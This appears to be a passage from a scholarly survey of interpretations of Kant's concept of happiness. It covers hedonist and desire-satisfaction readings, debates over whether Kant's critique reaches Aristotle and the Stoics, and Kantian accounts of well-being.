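Ruth is only "probably" happy in the second row because contentment could be a judgement or a feeling. She finds nothing to change in her condition, but she has no warm feeling about it. Contentment also differs from getting what one wants, since she might have paid off the farm as she wanted and then realized that she should have sold it years ago.

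Kant may not have noticed these differences because he thought that inclinations grow out of pleasure. If people want things because they have found them agreeable, getting them will usually be agreeable too, and someone like Ruth will be rare. His four examples in the *Groundwork* don't help us choose between the descriptions. The rich man surrounded by envy and worry, for example, may be unhappy because worry is unpleasant, or because he also wanted peace and doesn't have it.

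### Was Kant a hedonist?

Griffiths (1991), in *Kant's Psychological Hedonism*, holds that Kant "appears to be a thoroughgoing psychological hedonist" about man as phenomenon. A psychological hedonist thinks that people always act to get pleasure or avoid pain. By man as phenomenon, Kant means a human being as we find him in experience, whose conduct we can explain by causes. The same human being can also act on the moral law, and the hedonism does not apply to such action. Griffiths thinks Kant was influenced here by Locke or, even more plausibly, by the French philosopher Helvétius, since his *De l'esprit* (1758) was well known in Germany.

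Griffiths takes Kant's main doctrine to be that anyone who can act on a rational principle is wholly free, even while choosing dinner. Such a person is "not so much half a dog as no dog at all", so Griffiths does not infer that people are free only when they do their duty.

The best evidence for this reading is Kant's remark in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that a man who chooses by the agreeableness he expects asks only how much there will be, how long it will last and how easily he can get it. Together with Theorem II, the remark seems to cover every choice outside morality.

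Hedonism about motives holds that people always pursue pleasure, while hedonism about happiness holds that a happy life consists only of pleasure. Either could be true without the other. In *Kants Hedonismus*, Hildt (2020) attributes the second view to Kant and calls it prudential hedonism. The English utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were moral hedonists, who thought we have a basic duty to increase pleasure and reduce pain, whereas Epicurus mainly advised people on how to make their own lives go well. Hildt argues that Kant refuted moral hedonism but accepted prudential hedonism. He adds that philosophers today often dismiss hedonism about the good life for reasons that count only against moral hedonism.

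Hildt discusses some difficulties for his reading, including the vagueness of Kant's notion of pleasure and the question whether Kant could have a *theory* of the good life at all. The second looks more serious, because Kant denied that anyone can act on definite principles in order to be happy. On Hildt's reading, Kant can tell the woman who is thinking of moving to the coast that she should count agreeableness, but he can't tell her how much of it she will find there.

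Iain Morrisson went further in *Kant and the Role of Pleasure in Moral Action* (2008). According to Louden's review of the same title, Morrisson thinks Kant's account of how desires form commits him to a kind of hedonism, and that respect for the moral law moves people in much the same way as other feelings do. In that case the contrast between duty and everything else, on which Griffiths relies, would be less sharp. Louden replies that respect begins in pain, when the law strikes down our self-conceit, and turns into pleasure only when we realize the law comes from our own personality, so hedonism describes only half of the process. Morrisson also finds Kant's texts on respect ambivalent, and works out from Kant's account of ordinary motives what he *should* have said about it. That may produce a good theory, but it is weaker evidence of what Kant believed.

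Vazquez names a 1989 essay by Andrews Reath as an early challenge to the hedonist reading. Those who reject that reading can distinguish what explains a desire from what the desire is for. For example, a climber who wants to reach a certain summit would never have wanted this if she had hated her first climbs. But her desire is for the summit, and she could without confusion refuse a pill that would give her the same pleasure at home.

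A footnote in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* supports this distinction. When someone acts from inclination, Kant says, what interests him is "the object of the action (insofar as it is agreeable to me)". He wants the object itself, and its agreeableness explains why it interests him. Pendlebury (2025) agrees in *The Kantian's Desire* that Kant could connect happiness with pleasure without thinking that our inclinations aim at pleasure, and cites Jens Timmermann in support.

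The remark about amounts of agreeableness is harder to reconcile with the distinction. If amounts are all that concern Nadia, she should take the pill, provided the glow is as strong and lasts as long. But in the translation this report quotes, Kant says that the amount is the only thing that concerns a man "in order to decide his choice". He may therefore be describing how people rank the things they want, without saying that they want only pleasure. This seems to me too generous a reading of the whole remark, because Kant goes on to compare pleasure with money, which people normally want only for what it brings.

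In *Moral Literacy*, the collection that includes her essay *Rethinking Kant's Hedonism*, Barbara Herman allows that people need some desire to have a reason to act. But she holds that desires develop in response to rational principles, and that a desire can serve as a motive only when a conception of value informs it. A child who wants the biggest slice of cake may grow up to want to have people round for dinner, which he could not want without some idea of what hospitality is and why it is worth the trouble. If Herman is right, agreeableness alone explains rather little of what adults do.

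*Action, Hedonism, and Practical Law* (1995), a Columbia dissertation, argues that critics have unfairly condemned Kant's account of the part pleasure plays in acting from inclination, but also that he fails to prove there can be no practical law of happiness. On a more sensible psychology, a climber can want to reach the summit rather than to feel the pleasure of reaching it. Kant can then no longer dismiss her principle as one more way of seeking pleasure, as he does in Theorem II. He can still say that she has the principle only because climbing happens to please her.

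### Happiness as satisfied desire

Vazquez regards the hedonist reading as the standard one, but Rohlf (2013), in *Happiness in Kant and Rousseau*, says it is uncontroversial that Kant held a desire theory, on which happiness consists in satisfying one's desires. On a hedonist theory, a person can be happy while some of her most important desires go unsatisfied, because satisfying them would have been less pleasant. On a desire theory, she can be happy even if her life is unpleasant or painful, as long as she gets what matters most to her. Ruth is therefore happy on Rohlf's reading. He supports this reading with passages from across Kant's works, but one of them, the definition in Theorem II, on its face implies that she is unhappy.

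Rohlf contrasts Kant with Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1712–1778), who thought happiness is a lasting pleasure in one's own existence that comes from using one's powers. For Rousseau, a person who doesn't use his powers is missing some happiness even if he has no wish to use them. A desire theorist can't say this, because on that theory a person can't be worse off for lacking something he doesn't want.

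Kant agreed with Rousseau that society creates many of our desires. In his essays on history he wrote that reason, with the help of imagination, can "concoct desires" that answer to no natural drive. People compare themselves with their neighbours and start to want things they would otherwise have ignored. A man who wants the largest barn in the district will be dissatisfied as soon as someone builds a larger one, and if all his neighbours want the same thing, most of them must be disappointed. So even people with perfect foresight cannot satisfy all their inclinations.

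Rohlf argues that virtue improves a person's chances of happiness because it changes what she wants. If the man with the barn comes to care more about training his apprentices, his happiness depends less on his neighbours' building plans and no longer requires those plans to fail. Kant could accept this without basing duty on happiness, since the man would first have to become virtuous for moral reasons. But the benefit isn't guaranteed, because people who care about the happiness of others have more to grieve over, such as an apprentice's death from drinking.

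### Happiness as an order among ends

A list of satisfied desires is not yet a single end. The woman thinking of the coast wants quiet, her friends' company, dry lungs and a view of the sea, and she can't have them all. Pendlebury points out that Kant hardly ever equates happiness with the satisfaction of inclinations without adding that the satisfactions must be possible together and must extend over a whole life. Happiness is therefore a system, or in Pendlebury's phrase a "big end with little ends in it".

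Pendlebury means this to solve a problem about how desires can count as reasons. Christine Korsgaard has described a reflective person as stepping back from her desires and asking whether to act on them. Her critics reply that if desires are just impulses a person finds in herself, it is mysterious why they should bear on her decisions. Some of them conclude that human desires must already be products of reason, but Pendlebury thinks Kant can do without that conclusion. The woman's longing for the sea may come from anywhere, including childhood holidays. It matters to her decision because she already has the end of satisfying her inclinations in some orderly way, so each new inclination is a candidate for inclusion, though not all are included.

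To explain why everyone must have happiness as an end, Pinheiro Walla distinguishes two concepts of it in her 2022 book, *Happiness in Kant's Practical Philosophy*. The material concept is a particular person's idea of what her happiness must include. The formal concept is the need of finite rational agents to adopt principles of their own to act on. Only the formal concept is supposed to be inescapable, because a person who tried to give it up would have to adopt the end of having no ends, which is self-defeating.

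Lueck (2023), in *Review of Happiness in Kant's Practical Philosophy*, explains how the book connects this with the difference between wishing and willing. Someone can wish for complete happiness without committing herself to anything. But to will an end, she must also will the means, so she needs a conception of happiness that she could achieve, such as a rented cottage and a friend who visits in August. On this reading, the necessity of pursuing happiness comes from the nature of a finite rational will, not from our animal nature imposing it on reason from outside.

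Another reviewer of the book objected that Kant says we necessarily have *the end of happiness*, not merely that we necessarily have ends. The objection is strong, because a nun who plans her days around prayer and the care of the sick has plenty of ends, but it would be odd to say she is pursuing her own happiness for that reason alone. The argument about giving up all ends also has a gap, since a person could resolve to have no *other* end, or could treat having no ends as a policy rather than something to achieve.

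Pendlebury's explanation fits the text better. It builds on Kant's remark of 1788 that finite beings have needs. Other animals have needs too, but they don't think about the course of their lives. In an essay on the beginning of human history, Kant says that the expectation of the future is the decisive mark of human superiority and also an inexhaustible source of cares that animals are spared. For Pendlebury, happiness is the form that animal need takes in a being that knows it has a future. The nun also has this end, since she has to think about food for the winter. Korsgaard had objected that an end nobody can refuse conflicts with Kant's view that people choose their ends freely. Pendlebury answers that people don't choose to be rational animals but do choose the smaller ends that make up their happiness.

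This explains why people must take some interest in their own future, but that is much less than the "maximum of welfare" in every future condition that Kant demands in the *Groundwork*. Someone might provide sensibly for her old age without ever forming the idea of a maximum. Pendlebury's reading also implies that a person who ignores how her satisfactions fit together is imprudent. This favours Wood's criticism of the man with gout over Pinheiro Walla's defence of him, at least if the man never considers his future. But Kant's man does consider it, and doubts that dieting will improve it.

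Watson (1983) argued in *Kant on Happiness in the Moral Life* that uniting one's ends into a system requires the moral point of view, because prudence alone supplies no definite principle for organizing them. On his reading of Kant, morality is therefore opposed to self-conceit, the tendency to make one's own satisfaction the supreme principle, and not to happiness as such. Watson's view is close to Reflexion 7202, where a law of freedom has to come before happiness.

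Watson is right that prudence can't tell the woman how much company to give up for quiet. But morality can't tell her either, because both choices are permissible. People can also organize their lives without morality. An embezzler may fit his villa, school fees and secret pension into a coherent plan. Pendlebury allows for this by distinguishing two ways of having happiness as an end. A good person admits only ends that fit together and satisfy the moral law, while a bad person asks only whether they fit together. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, Kant says that good and bad people have the same incentives but differ in which one they make the condition of the other. So on Kant's account the embezzler has a conception of happiness but doesn't limit it by the moral law.

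### Excellence and beauty

Watson's best-known complaint is that Kant gives happiness too much value. In Watson's example, Clara, a violinist of sixty, works every morning on pieces that very few people can play. Her hands hurt, her career is over, and she would be more contented if she gardened. She has no duty to go on, but many people would think there is something fine in what she is doing. From Kant's idea of the highest good, Watson infers that anything besides virtue and happiness can be good only as a part or condition of happiness, so Clara's playing has no value unless it affects her contentment or satisfies her inclinations.

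On the desire reading, Kant can reply that Clara wants to play well, so playing well belongs to her happiness. That gives the right verdict for the wrong reason, because it makes her playing valuable only as long as she wants to play well. Kant can also appeal to the duty to develop one's talents, but then the value of her playing is moral, and Watson was asking whether anything outside morality could compete with both morality and happiness.

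Kant has a better defence in the opening of the *Groundwork*. He says that wit, courage and resoluteness are good in many respects, and that self-control and sober reflection even seem to be part of a person's "inner worth". He denies that they are good without limitation, since a cold-blooded villain is worse than a hot-headed one. But even if these qualities are good only in a person with a good will, it does not follow that they are good only because they make someone happy. Kant therefore need not accept Watson's inference from the highest good, though he never explained what other sort of value these qualities have.

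Dobe (2020), in *Kant's Aesthetics and the Problem of Happiness*, looks for a richer account of happiness in what Kant says about beauty. She starts from his lectures on anthropology, where he doubts that human beings can experience happiness as gratification or contentment. In the published *Anthropology* of 1798, he held that pain has to come before every enjoyment and that people cannot reach complete contentment in this life. If that is so, the nature of human feeling makes uninterrupted agreeableness impossible.

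Kant thinks pleasure in beauty is different because it does not depend on wanting to possess or use anything. A walker who stops to look at a meadow need not wish it were hers, and she expects other people to find it beautiful too. Dobe proposes this pleasure as a model for enjoying even food and drink, which Kant treats as private pleasures. Two people at a good dinner can attend to the meal and the conversation together instead of each thinking only of their own eating. She argues that this conception of happiness comes closer to the idea of happiness than gratification does, and that it may conform more easily to the moral law. The second point is plausible, because people who share an enjoyment have less reason to fight over it. However, someone who has not eaten since yesterday wants food first, whatever the manner of enjoying it.

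### What "empirical" means on these readings

Interpreters all agree that people need experience to find the *means* to happiness, and Kant could mean this when he calls happiness "empirical". But this can't be what disqualifies happiness as a foundation for morality, because people also need experience to do their duty. Kant says in the preface to the *Groundwork* that a priori moral laws require a power of judgement "sharpened through experience" to tell where they apply.

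He could also mean that experience supplies the *elements* of happiness. On the hedonist reading this is plainly true, since Tom could not have known what the medicine would feel like until he took it. It is less simple if Rohlf and Herman are right. The man with the barn discovers by experience that he wants to train apprentices, but he would not have that desire without having thought about what is worth doing, so reason has helped to produce the desire he finds in himself. Pleasure in beauty is also a mixed case. Kant says in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* that my judgement that I perceive an object with pleasure is empirical, but my judgement that everyone else ought to share the pleasure is a priori.

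The remaining possibility is that experience supplies the *form* of happiness, the idea of one end that takes in a whole life. Pinheiro Walla and Pendlebury both deny this, and Kant's statement that we know a priori that every human being has this end supports them. Pendlebury observes that, for Kant, being a finite rational being is enough both to have one's own happiness as an end and to be subject to duty. So Kant accepted an a priori element in happiness, as deeply rooted in us as duty, but did not think it yielded any law.

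This weakens the dependence claim but does not refute it, because the form does not determine what anyone should do. Marta's philosopher claims to know a priori that honesty is one of the elements of happiness, and that would determine what Marta should do with the money. Kant could not accept the philosopher's claim as it stands on any of these readings. If happiness is agreeableness, honesty belongs to it only for people who find honesty agreeable, and if it is the orderly satisfaction of inclinations, only for people who are inclined to be honest.

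## Whether the argument reaches Aristotle and the Stoics, a debate since 1996

On all the common readings of Kant, happiness is either pleasant feeling or the satisfaction of inclinations. Most of the ancient philosophers who based ethics on happiness thought it was neither. Terence Irwin, a historian of ancient philosophy, made this point in *Kant's Criticisms of Eudaimonism* (1996). The essay appeared in a collection edited by Stephen Engstrom and Jennifer Whiting, who wanted to question the usual picture of Aristotle and Kant as opposites.

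### Irwin's objection

Kant complained that ancient ethics ranks morality below something that is not moral. Irwin's objection goes roughly as follows.

1. Kant's complaint is fair if happiness is something we can describe without mentioning virtue, such as the satisfaction of sensory desire. Anyone who then bases morality on happiness values virtue only for what it brings.
2. Epicurus described happiness in this way, since he identified it with pleasure.
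3. The Stoics did not. They thought that being virtuous is what happiness consists in, so a Stoic who aims at happiness is not aiming at anything beyond virtue.
4. Plato and Aristotle counted other things as part of happiness, but they gave virtue first place among them.
5. So the complaint applies to Epicurus and misses the others.

As Vazquez reports, Irwin concluded that most of the ancients, and especially the Stoics, meet Kant's own requirements for a moral theory. Irwin thinks Kant sometimes saw this. Kant wrote that the Stoics "had chosen their supreme practical principle quite correctly". Yet he also criticized the structure of the ancients' theories, because they began by asking what the highest good is. If starting there always puts morality second, the Stoics cannot have chosen correctly.

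This is a strong objection to Kant's claim in 1788 that every principle resting on a desired object belongs to self-love, but it less clearly defeats his argument from heteronomy. Suppose someone asks a Stoic why virtue is worth choosing. If he says that virtue is happiness and that everyone wants to be happy, Kant can reply that the authority of virtue then depends on a desire. If he says instead that virtue is worth choosing regardless of what anyone wants, and that "happiness" is just the name for having what is most worth choosing, Kant can object to little except the name. Irwin's defence works only if the Stoics give the second answer.

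### Human nature and the meaning of virtue

Allen Wood argues in *Kant versus Eudaimonism* (2001) that Kant disagreed with the ancients about human nature, not about the ranking of values. On Wood's reading, Kant shared the views about value that had led Socrates and his successors to eudaimonism, but his view of human nature forced him to conceive of happiness differently. Wood places this conception in a modern revival of Epicureanism, along with those of Locke, Shaftesbury and the philosophers of the French Enlightenment.

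In his own essay in the 1996 collection, Wood explains how Aristotle and Kant differ over human nature. Aristotle saw no danger in a good person's self-love. Kant thought that even good people are inclined to put themselves first, and so always need a rule to check them. For example, Ines, who is fair-minded and enjoys being generous, is dividing her late mother's furniture between herself and her sister. Aristotle would trust her to see what is fair. Kant would expect her to find a reason that seems good to her for keeping the piano, and he would want her to ask whether she could accept that reason from her sister.

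Kant's picture seems more realistic. But the evidence that people favour themselves comes largely from observing them, so on Wood's account Kant's break with the ancients rests partly on experience. This does not undermine his a priori account of duty, because beings without vanity would be subject to the same moral law, though they would need fewer reminders of it.

Hill (1999), in *Happiness and Human Flourishing in Kant's Ethics*, contrasts Aristotelian flourishing with Kant's concept of happiness. For Aristotle and his followers, the final end was a life that people could objectively determine to be appropriate to human nature, rather than a condition such as contentment. A trait that kept someone from such a life was a vice even if it made his life pleasant and got him what he most wanted. Kant's concept of happiness includes no such standard, so a vicious person may well be happy.

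Hill also points out that the two philosophers meant different things by *virtue*. For Kant it is a strength of will that resists temptation. Aristotle's temperate person has reshaped his desires, so he has no temptation to resist. Kant particularly admired the son who very reluctantly gives up an enjoyment to care for his sick father. Aristotle would have called this son merely self-controlled and thought better of one who did it gladly. Strictly speaking, then, Kant separated virtue from happiness as he understood them, not as Aristotle did. Hill adds that even when happiness is understood in Aristotle's sense, Kant would not fully accept Aristotle's view of its value, though the two are closer there.

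### Kant's case against the Stoics and Epicureans

In the introduction to *Kant and Stoic Ethics*, Merritt (2025) remarks that philosophers who compare Kant with the ancients usually turn to Aristotle. Vazquez, in the same collection, finds this hard to justify historically. Kant read the Roman authors all his life, could still quote Lucretius from memory in old age, and owned an edition of Seneca. The ancient theories he discusses by name in the *Critique of Practical Reason* are mainly Stoic and Epicurean.

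His main argument against both schools comes in the second half of that book, where he asks how virtue and happiness fit together in the highest good.

1. The highest good contains both virtue and happiness, and the connection between them must be a necessary one.
2. Two things can have a necessary connection because the concept of one contains the other, as the concept of a triangle contains having three sides. Or they can have one because the first produces the second, as frost produces ice.
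3. The Epicureans and the Stoics both thought the connection was of the first kind, though they started from opposite ends.
4. But the principles of virtue and of one's own happiness are different in kind, and in the same person they often get in each other's way.
5. So neither concept contains the other. If there is a connection, virtue must somehow produce happiness.

A Stoic would reject the fourth step. The Roman general Regulus, a favourite Stoic example, gave himself up to the Carthaginians to be tortured because he had given them his word. Kant would say that he sacrificed his happiness to his duty. The Stoics, as Cicero reports them, said that Regulus did what was best for himself, because everything honourable is beneficial and nothing dishonourable is. They thought the torture, though painful, took nothing from him that happiness requires.

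Kant replied that the Stoics had left happiness out of the highest good and treated the wise man almost as a god who needs nothing. He was right about happiness in his own sense of the word, as Vazquez grants. But this helps Irwin's case, because if the Stoics left Kant's sort of happiness out of their theory, they can hardly have based morality on it.

Kant also repeated his objection to moral feeling against Epicurus, arguing that only people who already care about living well can get peace of mind from knowing that they do. He nevertheless thought the Epicureans and Stoics were closer than they seemed, since both praised the happiness that comes from being aware of one's own virtue. Epicurus differed chiefly in making that pleasure the motive for virtue, which Kant says the Stoics "quite rightly refused to do".

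### The Stoic's illusion

Kant thought that anyone who finds happiness in virtue is under an illusion, which he compared to an optical one. Pinheiro Walla and Kolomý, among others, take him to be describing the Epicureans. Vazquez argues that he was thinking mainly of Seneca, the Roman Stoic of the first century AD, who wrote that wisdom always brings joy and that this joy comes only from a consciousness of the virtues. Kant's self-contentment is very similar, since it too is stable, arises from the consciousness of virtue, and consists in feeling that one needs nothing. These similarities are good evidence for Vazquez's reading, though Kant does not name Seneca in the passage.

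In Vazquez's reconstruction, the illusion arises in this way:

1. Someone does what the moral law requires because the law requires it.
2. In doing so she masters her inclinations, and for the moment they do not trouble her.
3. Her freedom from them feels just like the satisfaction of getting what one wants.
4. She therefore takes something she has *done* for something pleasant that has happened to her.
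5. She concludes that virtue has made her happy.

A woman who no longer craves cigarettes may feel much the same relief as a smoker who has just lit one, but she would be wrong to conclude that she has had a cigarette.

Vazquez then asks why Kant would count this as an error of *self-love*, since the Stoics were far from self-indulgent. He answers that the Stoic becomes attached to an ideal of himself and bends the moral law to fit it. Cato killed himself to preserve his integrity, though Kant held that suicide violates a strict duty to oneself. Other Stoics neglected legitimate enjoyments, or found a duty in every trivial choice. Kant mocked the person who "strews all his steps with duties", and thought that such a person turns the government of virtue into a tyranny. Vazquez compares the Stoic to a utilitarian so eager to help people that he breaks his promises to do it. Both believe they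 are acting selflessly, but they are substituting their own judgment for the moral law.

This describes a certain kind of high-minded person convincingly, but it does not support the general charge that the Stoics based morality on their own happiness. Cato's fault, if it was one, looks more like pride. Seneca said that pleasure accompanies virtue but is neither its reward nor its motive, and Kant agreed that the Stoics had kept pleasure out of the motive. Someone can also misjudge what the feeling afterwards amounts to and still be right about why she ought to act.

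According to Vazquez, the Stoics derived their ideal of virtue from experience, because for them virtue consists in applying one's knowledge of the natural order. Kant could also object that such knowledge cannot give a law that binds every rational being, even if the Stoics were right about happiness.

### Doing well and faring well

Engstrom looked for agreement between Kant and Aristotle in their accounts of the highest good. He compared the role of external goods, such as friends, health and money, in Aristotle's view of happiness with the role of happiness in Kant's highest good. In both, virtue comes first and something else completes it.

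Sonny Elizondo, in *Kantian Eudaimonism*, thinks the highest good is the wrong place to look for agreement between Kant and Aristotle, and finds it elsewhere. His main reason is that Kant's highest good is the world that good people would produce if they could, whereas both philosophers think ethics is first about acting well and only then about what acting well produces. He also suspects, surely rightly, that Engstrom goes too far in treating external goods as something like a reward for acting well, since a generous man needs friends partly so that he has someone to be generous to.

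1. Aristotle's *concept* of happiness is living well and doing well. Pleasure, honour and virtue are rival *conceptions* of what that consists in.
2. Kant's concept of happiness is the satisfaction of inclinations, or the agreeableness that comes of it. People's conceptions differ because one of them likes quiet sunsets and another likes violent video games.
3. So Kant and Aristotle have different concepts, and when they both write about happiness they are talking past each other.
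4. Kant distinguishes faring well from doing well. How someone fares is a matter of what happens to her and how it feels. How she does is a matter of how she acts, and it determines her worth as a person.
5. Kant's happiness is a concept of faring well, and Aristotle's is a concept of doing well.
6. Kant gives his account of doing well when he writes about morality.
7. So in his account of morality Kant is answering the question that Aristotle asked about happiness. If a eudaimonist is someone who begins ethics with that question, Kant is one.

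The fourth step rests on a distinction between two kinds of action. Aristotle contrasts making something, such as a house, which is done for the sake of the house, with acting in the narrower sense, where the aim is to act well. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, Kant similarly says that rules for producing an effect are not part of practical philosophy. For example, "To hit that wall, fire the cannon at this angle" states a fact of physics as advice. He puts the whole doctrine of happiness in the same class because it tells people how to produce a certain state in themselves.

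Elizondo infers that Kant's deepest objection to an ethics of happiness is that it makes moral actions mere means of producing a feeling, rather than that happiness yields no definite laws. Moral actions would still be mere means if everyone had the same inclinations and so had to do the same things to be happy. The objection would also stand if people could know a priori which actions produce the feeling, so it counts against the dependence claim. But it applies only if happiness is a state that people bring about, so it doesn't apply to Marta's philosopher, who says that honesty is *part* of a life that goes well.

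Kant and Aristotle could share a question and still answer it differently. Kant insisted that the moral law must come before the good, which seems to reject Aristotle's approach. Elizondo replies that the law expresses what a rational agent is, so Kant is saying that our nature determines our good, just as Aristotle does in the function argument. He regards the remaining differences as a dispute among friends. But Aristotle meant human nature, and he compared people with plants, horses and oxen to find what was special about them. Kant meant the nature of any rational being. He thought that a principle based on human nature alone could be a practical rule but not a law, so he would hardly have considered the disagreement minor. The problem of relying on experience, first raised about happiness, now arises about human nature.

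Jeanine Grenberg goes further than Elizondo in *Kant's Deontological Eudaemonism* (2022). She argues that Kant had two notions of happiness, and that the rational one is essentially Aristotle's conception of happiness as unimpeded activity. Elizondo is sympathetic, but thinks she may be too quick to identify eudaimonia with proper functioning, which is only one conception of it.

### Whether happiness has to benefit the person who has it

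The most serious objection to Elizondo is that happiness in Aristotle's sense is supposed to be good *for* the happy person. Parents who want their daughter to be happy would not be satisfied to hear that she acts admirably but is miserable. If Aristotle thinks that acting well benefits the agent, and Kant denies that this is why we should do it, they still disagree about eudaimonism.

Elizondo answers that Aristotle does not think benefit is the main reason for acting morally either. A good life has to be some particular person's life, but at this level of generality, asking how to be happy is the same as asking how one should live. The actions it is good for an agent to do are the ones she must do to count as doing well, and they sometimes benefit her and sometimes benefit other people. Hill makes the related point that a fully virtuous person might live a happy life without aiming at one,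 because she attends to the choice in front of her.

Aristotle gives Elizondo some support. In Book IX of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says a good man will give up money, honours and even his life for his friends. But he adds that such a man keeps the greater good for himself, since he gets the fine action while his friend gets the money. Elizondo can say that this greater good is simply acting finely. Still, Kant never encourages people to do their duty by telling them they are getting the larger share.

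Aristotle's remarks on luck are harder for Elizondo to explain. Aristotle says that nobody calls a man happy who ended as King Priam did, after losing his sons and his city. Elizondo suggests that external goods matter because people cannot easily do fine things without resources, and that Kant could agree, since on his view willing an end includes summoning the means to it. This matches part of Aristotle's explanation, that great misfortunes hinder many activities. But Aristotle also says that they bring pain, which is probably the more obvious reason not to call Priam happy.

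If Vazquez is right that the Stoics saw virtue as the supreme *prudential* good, then Regulus really did benefit, and the reply does not work for them at all. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Commands, Chapter 3, “Eudaemonism,” Section 3.3.2*, John Hare considers a similar Stoic defence of eudaimonism. On this defence, reason is impartial, so the good of a rational being requires following the moral law, and achieving everyone's good is the same as achieving one's own good, properly understood. The defence needs a sharp distinction between what is good for people and what is merely convenient for them, as staying in Rome would have been for Regulus.

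Elizondo's reading also gives up part of what attracts people to ancient ethics. *Aristotelian Eudaimonism and the Dualism of Practical Reason* explains that eudaimonism seems to offer a single rational aim that can accommodate both morality and self-interest. Kant and Sidgwick thought reason could not coherently accommodate both without a God who ensures that acting morally benefits us. If Aristotle's happiness is only acting well, it cannot remove the conflict, because someone may act well and fare badly. Marta wanted to know whether returning the money would be better for her. On this reading, her philosopher can tell her only what Kant could, that she would be acting well.

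### Hare's two revisions

Elizondo leaves Kant's concept of happiness alone, but Hare thinks it needs correcting. As Moral Apologetics summarizes his argument, Kant's divisions are too strict, and his account of happiness needs two changes. First, Kant should admit a kind of gladness that is not the satisfaction of sensory inclination, such as delight in goodness. He already wrote about awe at the moral law and thought that people should come to do their duties gladly, but he left such pleasures out of his account of happiness. Second, he should stop tying happiness to pleasure. Someone who has finished building a boat is pleased because she thinks that building it was worth doing. The accomplishment is part of her happiness, and the pleasure depends on it.

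Hare finds the same fault in Kant's account of morality. Kant thinks people act either from inclinations that concern themselves or from a principle that applies to everyone. But a man may want his friend Peter to recover, not for his own benefit, and still not be willing to do as much for everyone in Peter's position. Hare thinks such a motive can deserve the highest moral esteem.

These corrections would remove the premise that Irwin attacked. Theorem II depends on a choice between the moral law and agreeableness, and the boat-builder and Peter's friend fit neither option. Hare still rejects eudaimonism as a "single-source view" of motivation, and wants to keep a separate concern for what is good in itself. He too combines a richer account of happiness with a refusal to base morality on it.

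### Contentment in acting well

Even if Kant's argument for separating morality from happiness succeeds, people may complain that a life of duty has too little to do with a good life. Elizondo (2016), in *Morality is its own Reward*, thinks the complaint assumes that happiness is all there is to well-being, which Kant did not have to assume. He argues that there is a second kind of well-being.

1. Kant says that God enjoys blessedness, which he describes as a complete well-being independent of all contingent causes.
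2. God has no senses, so God has no agreeable sensations.
3. Well-being must therefore be something more general than agreeableness, which both God and human beings can have.
4. The best candidate is contentment, in the sense of being motivated to stay in one's present condition, like someone who sits back after a good dinner with no impulse to get up.
5. Human beings have needs, and a need moves us to change our condition. We become content in one way by satisfying our inclinations, and this is happiness.
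6. But Kant also recognizes an intellectual contentment, the self-contentment that goes with awareness of virtue. In his lectures he says that if it extended to our whole existence it would be blessedness.
7. So human well-being includes both happiness and self-contentment, and the second comes from morality itself.

Kant thought we could work out what God would have to be like without claiming that God exists, so Elizondo can appeal to God simply as a rational being without the complications of a body.

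Elizondo admits that Kant's text poses a problem for him. In the second *Critique*, self-contentment is only negative, a relief from inclinations that one has mastered, and God has no inclinations to master. Elizondo says that Kant was at least conflicted, and proposes a better account than Kant gave.

That account faces the difficulty that morality seems always to require people to go and change something. If contentment means wanting to stay as one is, a conscientious person should be permanently discontented. Elizondo replies that good willing is an activity with its point in itself. A traveller who helps another passenger put a suitcase in the overhead locker doesn't want to go on lifting it for as long as possible, but nor does she only want the suitcase to be up there. She wants to act as it is good to act, and once the case is in, that means sitting down so that other people can get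 past. Her individual actions end, but her good willing continues through all of them. She wants to be doing what she is doing, and to that extent she is content.

This account is attractive, but it relies heavily on the definition of contentment. A man at a slot machine who no longer cares whether he wins, and only wants to keep playing, is also motivated to stay in his condition, yet few people would say that his life is to that extent going well. Elizondo could answer that the traveller's activity is good and the gambler's is not. But then well-being depends largely on the goodness of the activity, and contentment alone is not enough. The account is also in some tension with his later paper, which relies on a passage where Kant ties well-being to agreeable feeling. In 2016 he had argued that this passage could not be Kant's whole view.

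If the account can be repaired, it bears on the dependence claim. The link between good willing and self-contentment belongs to the nature of good willing, so nobody has to learn it by observing virtuous people. The traveller would then know a priori that acting well makes her life better in one respect. Yet she doesn't act for the sake of contentment, because she is content only as someone who acts for the sake of what is good, so duty would still come first. Elizondo adds that self-contentment is not enough for a human being, who also needs happiness, and that his argument does not show whether virtuous people get it.

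### What is good for a particular person

Well-being also seems to belong to individuals. *Kantian Objectivism and Subject-Relative Well-Being* (Ginther 2023) begins with the philosopher L. W. Sumner's test that something adds to my well-being only if it is good for *me*, however valuable it is in itself. A Kantian theory of the good human life seems likely to fail this test, since Timmermann has said it would be "highly objectivist", with nothing personal about it.

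Ginther takes the highest good to be Kant's full conception of well-being, with happiness as its natural part and morality as its supreme part. He argues that even the moral part varies from person to person. Kant thought that a butcher's work dulls his sympathy with animals, and that this sympathy is useful to morality. So a butcher has more reason than a librarian to preserve his sympathy. Similarly, the man with gout has a duty to look after his future even though he no longer wants to. Most people hardly notice this duty because they already want to do what it requires.

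These observations are sensible, but they do not meet Sumner's test. A doctor prescribes different diets for different patients without thinking that health is whatever each patient wants it to be. The butcher's circumstances mean that he needs more of the treatment than other people do to stay morally well, but they do not change what being morally well is. It is also doubtful that Kant meant the highest good as an account of what is good for someone, since he introduced it as the complete object of a moral will.

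Ginther is more convincing on the well-being of others. Kant lets the people we help decide what belongs to their happiness, and Ginther explains this by the respect they deserve as beings who set their own ends, even when their idea of happiness is muddled or changes from week to week. So although Kant thinks happiness is too indefinite to be a source of laws, we still have to take other people's ideas of it seriously.

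Kant was not entirely consistent about this, as his remarks on "bitter merit" show, and he made an exception for young children and the insane. Ginther argues that the exception does not fit Kant's own principles, since people who reason badly are still trying to live by reasons of their own. He also concludes that Kant forbids us to involve ourselves in other people's moral well-being. That seems too strong, because Kant says in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that friends have a duty to point out each other's faults, though he thinks this puts the friendship at risk.

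On Ginther's reading, people should attend to the moral side of their own well-being and to the natural side of everyone else's. Marta, for example, should worry about whether she is honest and whether her neighbour is happy. This view is unusual because most theories of well-being assume that what is good for me is the same sort of thing as what is good for you. It gives individual happiness a secure place in a Kantian life, but only through other people's duties, so how well Marta fares depends a good deal on the people around her.

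## Whether happiness is a purely psychological concept, from 1996 to 2026

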